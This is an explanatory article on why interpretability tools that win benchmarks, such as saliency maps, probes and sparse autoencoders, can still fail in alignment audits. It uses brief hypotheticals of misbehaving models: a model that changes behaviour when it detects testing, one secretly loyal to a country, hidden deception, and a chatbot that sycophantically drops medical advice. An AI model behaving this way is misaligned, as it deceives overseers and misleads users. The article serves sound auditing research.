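# Why interpretability methods that win benchmarks can still fail at downstream safety tasks

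## Interpretability methods, benchmark scores and safety audits

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies why a trained model produces its outputs. Engineers decide how a neural network learns, but its behaviour after training depends on millions or billions of numerical weights whose meaning nobody can read directly. An interpretability method, or tool, is a procedure that turns such a model into something a person can inspect, such as a heat map laid over a photograph or a paragraph of English. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system "in understandable terms to a human".

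Much of the interest in interpretability comes from safety. A developer can test a model's answers for months without covering every situation it will meet. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that models with identical answers may compute them in quite different ways, and that a model may recognise that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour. An alignment audit is an investigation of a model for hidden or unintended behaviours or goals. An auditor who can only send prompts and read replies has black-box access. An auditor with white-box access can also examine the model's internal computation, which nearly every method below requires. Researchers hope that white-box tools will expose faults that a careful conversation would miss. Many of these tools score well on the field's own benchmarks, but a high score doesn't guarantee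 that they will find such faults.

### The main kinds of method

The easiest family to picture is feature attribution, which gives each part of an input a score for how much it mattered to the output. For images, researchers draw the scores as a heat map and call it a saliency map. Suppose a classifier has labelled a photograph "dog". Write $x$ for the pixel values and $S(x)$ for the dog score. The plain gradient method computes

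$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x},$$

which holds one number per pixel: how fast the dog score would change if that pixel changed slightly. This takes a single backward pass through the network, as Chaszczewicz (2023) explains in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, so it costs almost nothing. The map is bright where the gradient is large, and one hopes to see the dog.

The gradient has a known weakness called saturation: when a network is already confident in its answer, small changes to the input barely move the score, so a pixel that mattered a great deal can receive a gradient close to zero. Gradient times input, $x \odot \partial S/\partial x$, multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, partly to address this. The two methods can disagree even on a toy model. If $S = 3x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and the input is $(0.1, 2)$, the gradient is $(3, 0.5)$ and ranks the first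 feature higher, while gradient times input is $(0.3, 1)$ and ranks the second higher. Neither ranking is wrong, because the gradient measures sensitivity to a change in the input, while the product measures how much each feature contributed to this particular score.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) contains compact definitions of three more variants:

- SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the input, which removes speckle.
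- Integrated Gradients takes the average gradient over a series of images that fade in from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real one, and multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between that pixel's real value and its baseline value.
- Guided Backpropagation alters the backward pass itself, setting negative gradients to zero at each ReLU (a common unit that passes positive values and blocks negative ones).

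The remaining methods work on activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a long vector of these numbers for every token at each layer. We write $h$ for one such vector.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a property. To test whether the activations encode the sentiment of a film review, a researcher collects activations $h$ from reviews already labelled positive or negative and fits $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. If the probe does well on new reviews, the information is present in the activations. But as Barez and colleagues stress, this does not show that the model's later layers use it. A probe also needs labelled examples, so its user must already know what to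 look for.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels in advance. An SAE is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i, \quad \text{with nearly all } z_i = 0.$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a latent. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses gender bias as its example. If one latent responds to gender and another to professions, an investigator can check whether the two tend to be active together. Once the latents have been found, a person or another model labels them "gender" and "profession" by reading the texts on which each is most active and guessing what those texts have in common.

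Steering changes a model's activations instead of reading them. Barez and colleagues describe a medical chatbot that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then gives in when the patient insists that it is only stress. To make the chatbot hold to its advice, a developer writes pairs of contrasting texts, one holding to an assessment and one abandoning it to please the user. The average difference between their activations is the steering vector, and the developer adds a multiple of it to the model's activations as the model writes. Auditors also use steering for diagnosis. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes a tool that shows an investigator the target model's normal reply next to one steered towards honesty or confession.

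The logit lens reads out next-token scores from a language model's middle layers. At its last layer, the model multiplies the activation by a matrix $W_U$ to score every possible next token. The lens applies the same matrix to a middle-layer activation $h$, computing $W_U h$. Given the sequence A B C A B, where C is the natural continuation, the lens might show C entering the top twenty candidates halfway through a twelve-layer model and ranking first by the end. The lens can mislead when middle layers hold information in a format that doesn't match $W_U$.

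An activation oracle is a language model that researchers train to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, illustrate it with a model trained to play the word game Taboo, which hints at a secret word, "tree", and never says it. The auditor runs the game-playing model on a prompt and copies out its activations. The auditor then writes a question for the oracle with placeholder tokens in it, and at each placeholder adds a copied vector $v$ to the oracle's own early activation $h$, rescaled to match:

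$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The oracle answers in ordinary text. It is trained on questions with known answers: what instructions a chatbot was following, whether a film review is positive, and which words came just before or after. Its reliability on other questions has to be tested.

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a verbalizer to describe an activation in words and a reconstructor to rebuild the activation from that description alone, so that the rebuilt vector matches the original. Their introductory example is a couplet whose first line has someone see a carrot and "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model has written anything more, the description of its activation already mentions a rabbit,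 which the model goes on to use as the rhyme. SAEs and NLAs both compress an activation and rebuild it, but an NLA uses English instead of a learned dictionary (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026), so nobody has to attach labels afterwards.

### What a benchmark scores and what an auditor needs

Early work judged saliency maps by their appearance, so a map that cleanly outlined an object, such as a dog, counted as better. According to Chaszczewicz, none of the gradient variants above was introduced with a quantitative evaluation. *SmoothGrad* (2017) attributed this to the lack of a ground truth to compare maps against.

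Later benchmarks try to measure faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and what the model computes. They usually do this by intervening on the model. For example, if a method assigns an importance $a$ to a component, such as a patch of pixels or a latent, the evaluator removes that component and records the change $s$ in the model's output. Barez and colleagues list the correlation between $a$ and $s$ over many inputs as one standard metric. When a method produces descriptions, benchmarks may also score label quality, based on whether different people give a latent the same label and whether the label lets someone predict which new texts will activate it.

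SAEs and NLAs also get a reconstruction score. One version is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation and $\bar{h}$ the average one. It equals 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a method that returns the average every time. Another version, loss recovery, puts the rebuilt activations back into the model and measures how much of its performance survives. If the model's prediction loss is 2.0 normally, 6.0 with the activations wiped and 2.4 with the rebuilt ones, loss recovery is $(6.0-2.4)/(6.0-2.0) = 0.9$.

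These are all proxy metrics, which researchers use because they are easier to compute than what they care about. An auditor needs to reach a correct conclusion about a model whose faults are unknown. Such a model might be secretly loyal to one country and show it only when a conversation turns to a few topics. Reconstruction scores are averaged over ordinary text, so a behaviour that appears in one conversation in ten thousand barely affects them. An SAE could recover 90% of the model's performance and still miss the loyalty entirely.

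Descriptions in plain English have a similar problem. An NLA is trained to produce descriptions from which the reconstructor can accurately rebuild the activation vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this objective doesn't require the text's meaning to have anything to do with the activation. They rely on the models' starting point and a penalty for drifting from it to keep the text readable. They also warn that descriptions can include confabulated details, such as naming a king whom a passage about a historical dynasty never mentions.

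Negative conclusions are even harder to justify, and an auditor has to draw one to clear a model for release. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30 per cent of a model's computation and finds no mechanism for deception, although there may be one in the other 70 per cent.

Some newer evaluations come closer to the auditor's problem. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether NLA descriptions reveal knowledge that a model can't or won't state when asked, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. Unlike an auditor, though, the evaluator has chosen the attribute beforehand and knows the correct answer.

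### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted interpretability evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is. Application-grounded evaluation has real users do a real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of an explanation, and the researcher checks whether they make fewer mistakes. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can do it. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from an explanation and an input, or say how the input would have to change to get a different output. In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher computes a formal proxy for interpretability, such as the number of features a model uses, without any human participants.

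Reconstruction and faithfulness scores are functionally grounded. Label quality sits on the border, since sometimes people do the judging and sometimes a model does.

Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted proxies, but thought them most appropriate once human studies had validated the kind of model in question, and perhaps also for immature methods or where experiments on people would be unethical. They listed the question of which proxies suit which real applications as an open problem, and suggested studying it with a large table that has tasks as rows, methods as columns, and in each cell how well the method performed on the task. Today this would be called a question of predictive validity, meaning how well a benchmark score predicts performance on the task that matters. They expected the table to be expensive to fill, because each cell requires an experiment in a real application.

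That obstacle has shrunk somewhat because evaluators can now use investigator agents, which their scheme predates. These are AI agents given tools and instructions to find out what is wrong with a target model. An agent can repeat an investigation hundreds of times, which no human team would agree to do. However, these tests don't involve a real user, and they usually don't involve a real fault either.

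### Uplift

To say that a tool helped, one has to know how the investigation would have gone without it. Uplift is the difference:

$$U = P(\text{correct conclusion} \mid \text{with the tool}) - P(\text{correct conclusion} \mid \text{without the tool}),$$

all else equal, meaning the same investigator, the same target models, the same time and the same other tools. Barez and colleagues give formulas of this shape for two narrower jobs, predicting a model's behaviour and repairing its errors. The subtraction matters because a capable investigator will find many faults just by talking to the model, and the tool deserves no credit for those. Uplift can also be negative. Tools use up time, and a misleading one sends the investigator after faults that aren't there.

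The size of an SAE's uplift depends on what it is compared with. Suppose an agent reaches the right answer in 35 per cent of investigations with only a chat window, 45 per cent when it also has an SAE, and 50 per cent when it has a simple prompt generator instead of the SAE. The SAE's uplift is 10 percentage points over plain chat but minus 5 against the prompt generator, and an auditor choosing between the two tools should care about the second figure. The prompt generator is a baseline, a simpler or less resource-intensive procedure that a method must beat to show that it adds something. With only 20 investigations in each condition, the 10-point difference would have a standard error of about 15 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

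Someone also has to know the fault to mark each conclusion right or wrong. Researchers therefore train models to have a known behaviour, called model organisms, and use them in auditing games, where investigators who do not know the behaviour try to find it.

### From a high score to a useful tool

A high benchmark score is good evidence that a tool will help in an audit only if several things are true together.

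1. The tool's output depends on the model. A saliency map that stays the same after someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers, the test proposed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, cannot be showing what the network learned. Tests like this are sanity checks: any valid method must pass, though passing does not show that the method is useful.
2. The score measures the output. If an evaluator blanks out pixels and the dog score falls, the pixels may have mattered, or the network may simply be reacting to a damaged image unlike any it saw in training.
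3. The output adds to what cheaper means give. A probe that detects flattery is of little use to an auditor who can see the flattery in the replies.
4. The user can turn the output into a conclusion. Fifty accurate latents for every word of a transcript help only an investigator who notices the two that matter. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for tools that do well when tested alone and fail to improve an agent's investigations.
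5. The test models resemble real ones. A behaviour that researchers trained in on purpose may leave plainer traces than a fault that arose by accident in ordinary training.

Researchers have seen each of these links fail. If each link had an 80% chance of holding, and the links were independent, all of them would hold only about a third of the time. They probably aren't independent, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests how a tool can look respectable at every stage and still be a poor choice for an audit. It makes sense to check first whether the tool's output depends on the model, because this check needs no volunteers or known fault, and a tool that fails it can be dropped before anyone spends money on the other checks.

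## Testing whether an explanation depends on the model

Julius Adebayo and colleagues at Google Brain described two versions of this check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The researcher either replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers or retrains the network on labels unrelated to the images, then makes new saliency maps for the same images and compares them with the originals. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a great deal.

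Adebayo's team tested these methods on image classifiers in 2018, so an auditor of a language model is unlikely to use them. The dispute that followed still matters because it clarified how to interpret this kind of test, which researchers have since applied to sparse autoencoders and probes.

### Randomising the weights

The largest network in the experiments was Inception v3, which classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection. The others were small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). The main procedure runs from the top of the network, nearest the output, to the bottom:

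1. Compute a saliency map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random draws and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer or block as well, recompute, and continue until nothing learned remains. Inception v3 takes 17 such steps.

A second variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest intact, which shows which layers a map depends on.

Adebayo's team measured the similarity between two maps in four ways. The first two use Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels in each map by score and compares the rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The team computed it once with signed scores and once with absolute values, which treat evidence for "dog" and evidence against it alike. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch. The fourth compares the directions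 of the edges in each map.

The plain gradient and GradCAM passed. GradCAM uses gradients to weight the outputs of the last convolutional layer and produces a coarse heat map. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed, however much of the network the researchers randomized. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps, also failed. The measures disagreed about gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. A viewer could still make out the photographed bird in their maps after the researchers had randomized several blocks, and the correlation of absolute values stayed high, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed.

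A model with two features reproduces this disagreement. Let $S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and let the input be $(10, 0.1)$.

| | Trained weights (0.5, −0.3) | Random weights (−0.4, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0.5, −0.3) | (−0.4, 0.6) |
| Larger in absolute value | feature 1 | feature 2 |
| Gradient times input | (5, −0.03) | (−4, 0.06) |
| Larger in absolute value | feature 1 | feature 1 |

The gradient of a linear model is just its weights, so new weights give a new ranking. Gradient times input ranks feature 1 first both times because its input value, 10, is a hundred times feature 2's value of 0.1. Feature 2 could overtake it only with a weight more than a hundred times the size of feature 1's. If both weights come from the same normal distribution centred on zero, that happens in about 0.6% of draws. So the input determines the ranking for nearly any model. The signs do depend on the model,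 and feature 1 goes from raising the score by 5 to lowering it by 4, but a heat map of absolute values doesn't show this change.

### Randomising the labels, and the edge detector

For the second test, Adebayo's team shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it got more than 95% of the training images right. Such a network can only memorise the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. If a map of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

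Gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation maps changed too, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have accepted them as sensible. Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input maps again changed mainly in sign, and the digit was plainly visible in them.

The team compared these maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing routine that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no model or training data, yet its output closely resembles a Guided Backpropagation map. The outline of a bird suggests that the network relied on the bird, and a viewer who knows that the answer is "bird" has little reason to doubt it.

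A network can produce edges without learning anything. Take one that slides a single 3×3 filter $w$ over an image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Its gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{u,v} w_{uv}\,a_{i+u,\,j+v},$$

where $u$ and $v$ each run over −1, 0 and 1, and $a$ is 1 wherever the filter gave a positive result and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform patch of sky all the nearby values of $a$ are the same, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge some values of $a$ switch, and the gradient differs from its surroundings. This holds for a random filter as well as a trained one.

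### The objections

The first objection appeared before the full paper. An earlier workshop version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), had included Integrated Gradients among the methods whose explanations barely change when the model's weights are randomised. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in a paper with the same title prefixed by *A Note about*. They attributed the result to two choices in the analysis.

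One choice that inflated the correlation was including black pixels. When Integrated Gradients uses a black baseline, every black pixel scores exactly zero whatever the weights are, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. Shared zeros raise a rank correlation so much that two random positive vectors with half their entries zero in the same places correlate above 0.8. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was random. Two random vectors, each multiplied by the same image, give 0.42, so the ranking no longer reflected the trained network. The other choice was taking absolute values. Keeping the signs reduced the correlation to zero, even with the black pixels included.

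The full paper addressed this by reporting both versions of the correlation, and the two sides ended up close to agreement. The numbers that Integrated Gradients produces do depend on the model, but the usual visualization of them mostly shows the input. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map regardless of the weights. It also found that conclusions about images don't transfer directly to text. Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that the experiment had not shown attribution methods to be untrustworthy, not that the methods were trustworthy.

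Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of task. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A good map for a trained network highlights that digit, and so may a map for a random network that represents the image reasonably well. The maps then agree because there is only one thing to highlight, so their agreement is not evidence against the method. In causal inference terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the researcher tests it on.

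They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should depend on a part of the image that an untrained one would not. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the damaged images. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained the network to name the one that belonged to a fixed group of five classes. Guided Backpropagation passed these tests as clearly as the plain gradient did. Its map for the trained network covered the espresso, while its map for the untrained network covered both pictures.

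This refutes the strongest reading of the 2018 result, that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. On ordinary photographs, however, the method's maps for trained and random networks still look alike. Yona and Greenfeld argued that since both methods pass when the tasks are chosen well, the test may be too weak to help choose between them.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a contradiction between two kinds of test. In the first, the researchers took the 30 patches of an image that an explanation method scored highest, replaced them one after another with blurred copies, and recorded how far the class score fell. Averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images, the patches chosen by Guided Backpropagation mattered more than those chosen by the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. The same was true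 of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the units at each layer. Several of the researchers had helped invent LRP. Yet both Guided Backpropagation and LRP do badly on tests that randomise the model's weights, and Binder and colleagues gave two reasons for this.

The similarity measure rewards noise. SSIM contains the factor

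$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, $\sigma_{AB}$ is zero and the similarity is close to its minimum. A "method" that ignores the model and prints fresh static every time would get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps explain why the plain gradient did so well.

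Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. The lower layers stay unchanged until the end, so a patch of lake that has no effect on their output cannot affect the network's output either. A faithful map should leave that patch dark both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Units with large activations also tend to dominate under random weights, for the same reason that an input of 10 dominated an input of 0.1. If the activations in one group are at least ten times larger than those in another group of equal size, a theorem by Binder and colleagues shows that random weights have at most about a 3% chance of letting the weaker group match a positive contribution from the stronger one. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. In one such network, randomising a single layer left the 1,000 class scores clearly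 correlated with the originals. An accurate explanation should therefore stay much the same when randomisation has little effect on the model.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two ways to repair the test. The Smooth version averages out noise by sampling before it compares maps. The Efficient version randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, instead of comparing maps. Static fails the Efficient version because it is equally complex before and after randomisation. An edge detector also fails because its output stays the same. An earlier workshop version, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), reported that both variants made the test more reliable.

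None of the critics rejects the principle behind the test. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should debug a model with a method whose output doesn't depend on it, and Binder and colleagues would keep the test as a yes-or-no check. They object to using similarity scores to rank the methods that pass. The occlusion results are harder to interpret because most ImageNet photographs show one centred object, and blurring its outline would hurt almost any classifier. A method that mostly draws outlines could therefore do well without showing anything particular to the network being explained. A map that looks the same for a trained network and one with randomized weights may well mark pixels that matter, but an auditor can't use it as evidence of what the trained network learned.

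### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the same model before any training;
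- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, either including or excluding the embeddings (the table that turns each token into its starting vector);
- as a control, the trained model with fresh random vectors in place of its token embeddings, so that the same word looked different each time it came up.

For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents. A large language model labelled each one, then used the label to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activated the latent. The label score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

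On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. On the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as models grew. This trend is a problem for auditors, because the models they examine will usually be far larger than any Pythia model.

A random network can yield latents with good labels because its input text already has sparse structure, with most words and topics absent from any given sentence. Suppose each token vector is $x = Dz + \text{noise}$, where $z$ lists the few things present and the columns of $D$ are their directions. A layer with random weights $W$ turns this into $Wx = (WD)z + W\,\text{noise}$, which contains the same sparse $z$ along new directions. An SAE can recover a latent for "Tuesday" from an untrained network because the word was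 in the input. Heap and colleagues show with toy models that random networks may also make such structure sparser, though they leave open whether preserved or increased sparsity explains their results.

The comparison with saliency maps is limited, because Adebayo's team found that some of the explanations themselves hardly changed, while Heap and colleagues found similar scores for different latents. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract features, but in randomised models latents kept responding to one or a few tokens. They say they aren't claiming that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models, and they cite earlier work on chess-playing transformers, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than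 from random ones. Their result weakens the case for treating the average label score as evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned.

### Partly random sparse autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which decides which latents are active and how strongly, and a decoder, which holds the directions $d_i$ that the latents stand for. The team built three baselines:

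- Frozen Decoder: the directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns as usual.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder: the directions start random and may move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)
- Frozen Encoder: the encoder's weights stay random, which largely fixes the contexts that trigger each latent, while the activation thresholds and the directions learn.

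If learned directions raise the standard scores, a fully trained SAE should easily beat all three. The main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. The results were close, with trained SAEs getting a label score of 0.90 against 0.87 for the baseline. On sparse probing, which tests whether a single latent can classify texts by a property such as sentiment, they scored 0.72 against 0.69. On causal editing, they scored 0.72 against 0.73. This test swaps latents between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan but keep French as its language.

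All three baseline figures belong to the Soft-Frozen Decoder. The fully frozen versions mostly did worse:

| Score | Trained | Soft-Frozen Decoder | Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The explained-variance row comes from a different type of SAE. The two fully frozen probing scores come from a sparsity setting at which the trained SAE also scored 0.70. Only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's latents had label scores above 0.7.

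The soft constraint leaves the baseline a lot of room to learn. Gemma's activations here have 2,304 dimensions. Among 73,728 random directions in such a space, the one closest to any given target typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with it. A cosine limit of 0.8 lets a latent turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to raise that similarity to nearly 0.7. The baseline can therefore match trained SAEs without showing that random directions work as well as learned ones, and on reconstruction and causal editing random directions do clearly worse. The probing result is more damaging, because there even fixed random directions did about as well as learned ones. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match any concept by chance.

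Their other experiment used artificial activations, so the true features were known. Each activation had 100 dimensions and was made by adding up about 20 features from a list of 3,200 random directions. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. One of these, the standard design BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for every input, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, with some features much rarer than others, all four explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. This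 is a worry for audits, because the behaviour an auditor is looking for may be rare. The artificial features were independent of one another, though, and the features of a real model probably aren't.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) examined metrics for SAEs trained on image models. Only two reliably separated trained SAEs from untrained ones, and the team had proposed both. One measures how well groups of latents match attributes that people have marked in the images. The other uses pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped, and checks that the matched latents switch on or off as the attribute changes. Larger dictionaries match more attributes by chance, so the team subtracts the score of an SAE with random weights.

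### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the thousands of comparisons it made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since saliency maps, probes, SAEs and even methods that intervene on a model can all return plausible explanations of random networks. It proposes treating an explanation as an estimate computed from limited data, reporting its uncertainty, and testing it against stated alternatives.

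The simplest alternative is that random computation would have produced an equally good explanation. The researcher chooses a score $T$, such as a probe's accuracy, and computes it for the real model. The researcher then randomises the model $B$ times, repeats the whole analysis on each copy to get $T_1, \dots, T_B$, and calculates

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}.$$

With 100 random copies, none of which does as well as the real model, $\hat{p}$ is 1/101, or about 0.01.

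*The Dead Salmons* applies this test to three probes. The first predicts whether a film review is positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model. It beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish it from probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT at any layer. The second predicts parts of speech, and it beat the random copies only at BERT's middle layers. The third predicts the latitude and longitude of named places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and they still explained 38% after passing through random layers. The trained model's last layers explained clearly more, so training had added some geographic information to what the names already provided.

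The probes correctly detect sentiment in the activations of a random BERT, because the review contains words like "dreadful". Their success doesn't show that the model computed the sentiment. An auditor who probes for deception faces the same problem if the deceptive transcripts contain different words from the honest ones.

The test is quick to run on probes because they take little time to fit, and some alternatives, such as shuffling the labels, don't need a second network. The test is harder to apply to SAEs because each one took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours to train on a single processor. An auditor testing 1,000 latents separately, with the usual correction for making 1,000 comparisons, would need almost 20,000 random copies. In practice, researchers train a few random versions and compare averages, which helps evaluate the SAE as a whole but provides little evidence about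 an individual latent, such as one labelled "deception".

### What passing shows

A method passes if its output or score changes when the model's learned weights change. Passing is weak evidence that the method explains the model, because a program that turned a checksum of the weights into a coloured pattern would also pass. A failure is more informative to an auditor, provided the test was fair. A fair test uses a task where the explanation of a trained model should differ from that of a random one, randomizes the whole network, and keeps the signs of the values when comparing explanations.

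Some recent work uses the check in this limited role. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which describes a method for reading concepts from a model's neurons, requires nine checks before anyone uses the method on a new model. Only two have a pass mark. Both compare the reading with what chance or arithmetic alone would produce, and if either fails, nobody should use the reading. The other seven measure how much the reading depends on factors such as the number and length of the prompts, and their results limit what a user may conclude.

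Even an explanation that beats every random alternative may be one of several that fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example, a model that copies its input to two internal units, A and B, and answers yes if either is on. An analysis that looks for the smallest part of the model able to reproduce its answers may return A alone or B alone, and either result is correct by that standard. If yes were a harmful answer, an auditor who was told only about A and disabled it would not change the model's behavior, because B can produce the same answer on its own.

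## Testing whether the benchmark score measures the explanation

An explanation can depend on the model and still get a better score than it deserves. One way to test a score is to submit something that should do badly, such as a random ranking of pixels or a verdict on a label made without reading it, and see whether it does. Researchers have tested many of the field's standard scores this way. Several failed, for different reasons, so they need different fixes.

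### Deletion scores for saliency maps

The oldest of these scores, now mostly of historical interest, are deletion scores like the one Binder and colleagues computed with blurred patches. The better the map, the faster the network's confidence should fall as the evaluator deletes the top-ranked pixels. A common summary is the area over the perturbation curve,

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big),$$

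averaged over many images, where $f(x^{(k)})$ is the confidence after $k$ deletions. If the confidence in "dog" starts at 0.9 and drops to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 over three deletions, the score is (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.7)/4 = 0.35. If it only drops to 0.85, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is about 0.09.

The evaluator usually fills a deleted pixel with a flat average colour, so the model's confidence may fall because of the unnatural grey patches as well as the missing information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, separated the two effects using ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs cut its accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered the same way got 63.5% right, so missing information accounted for only about 13 of the 76 points lost.

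The proposed remedy, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), computes a map of pixel importance for every training and test image, replaces between 10% and 90% of the pixels in order of importance, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the maps have found the pixels that matter, the new networks should do badly. Testing 18 methods on three collections of photographs, with five levels of deletion and five repeats, took 1,350 training runs. The plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking. Only two methods clearly beat it. Both make maps of many noisy copies of an image, then one averages the squared maps and the other takes their variance.

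Retraining is a problem because it produces a different network from the one the map was supposed to explain. Suppose a classifier recognises horses by a photographer's watermark, and a saliency map correctly highlights the watermark. When the evaluator deletes the watermark and retrains, the new network learns to recognise horses by their shape. Accuracy barely falls, so the correct map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant inputs can hide an effect, and they test several levels of deletion partly for this reason.

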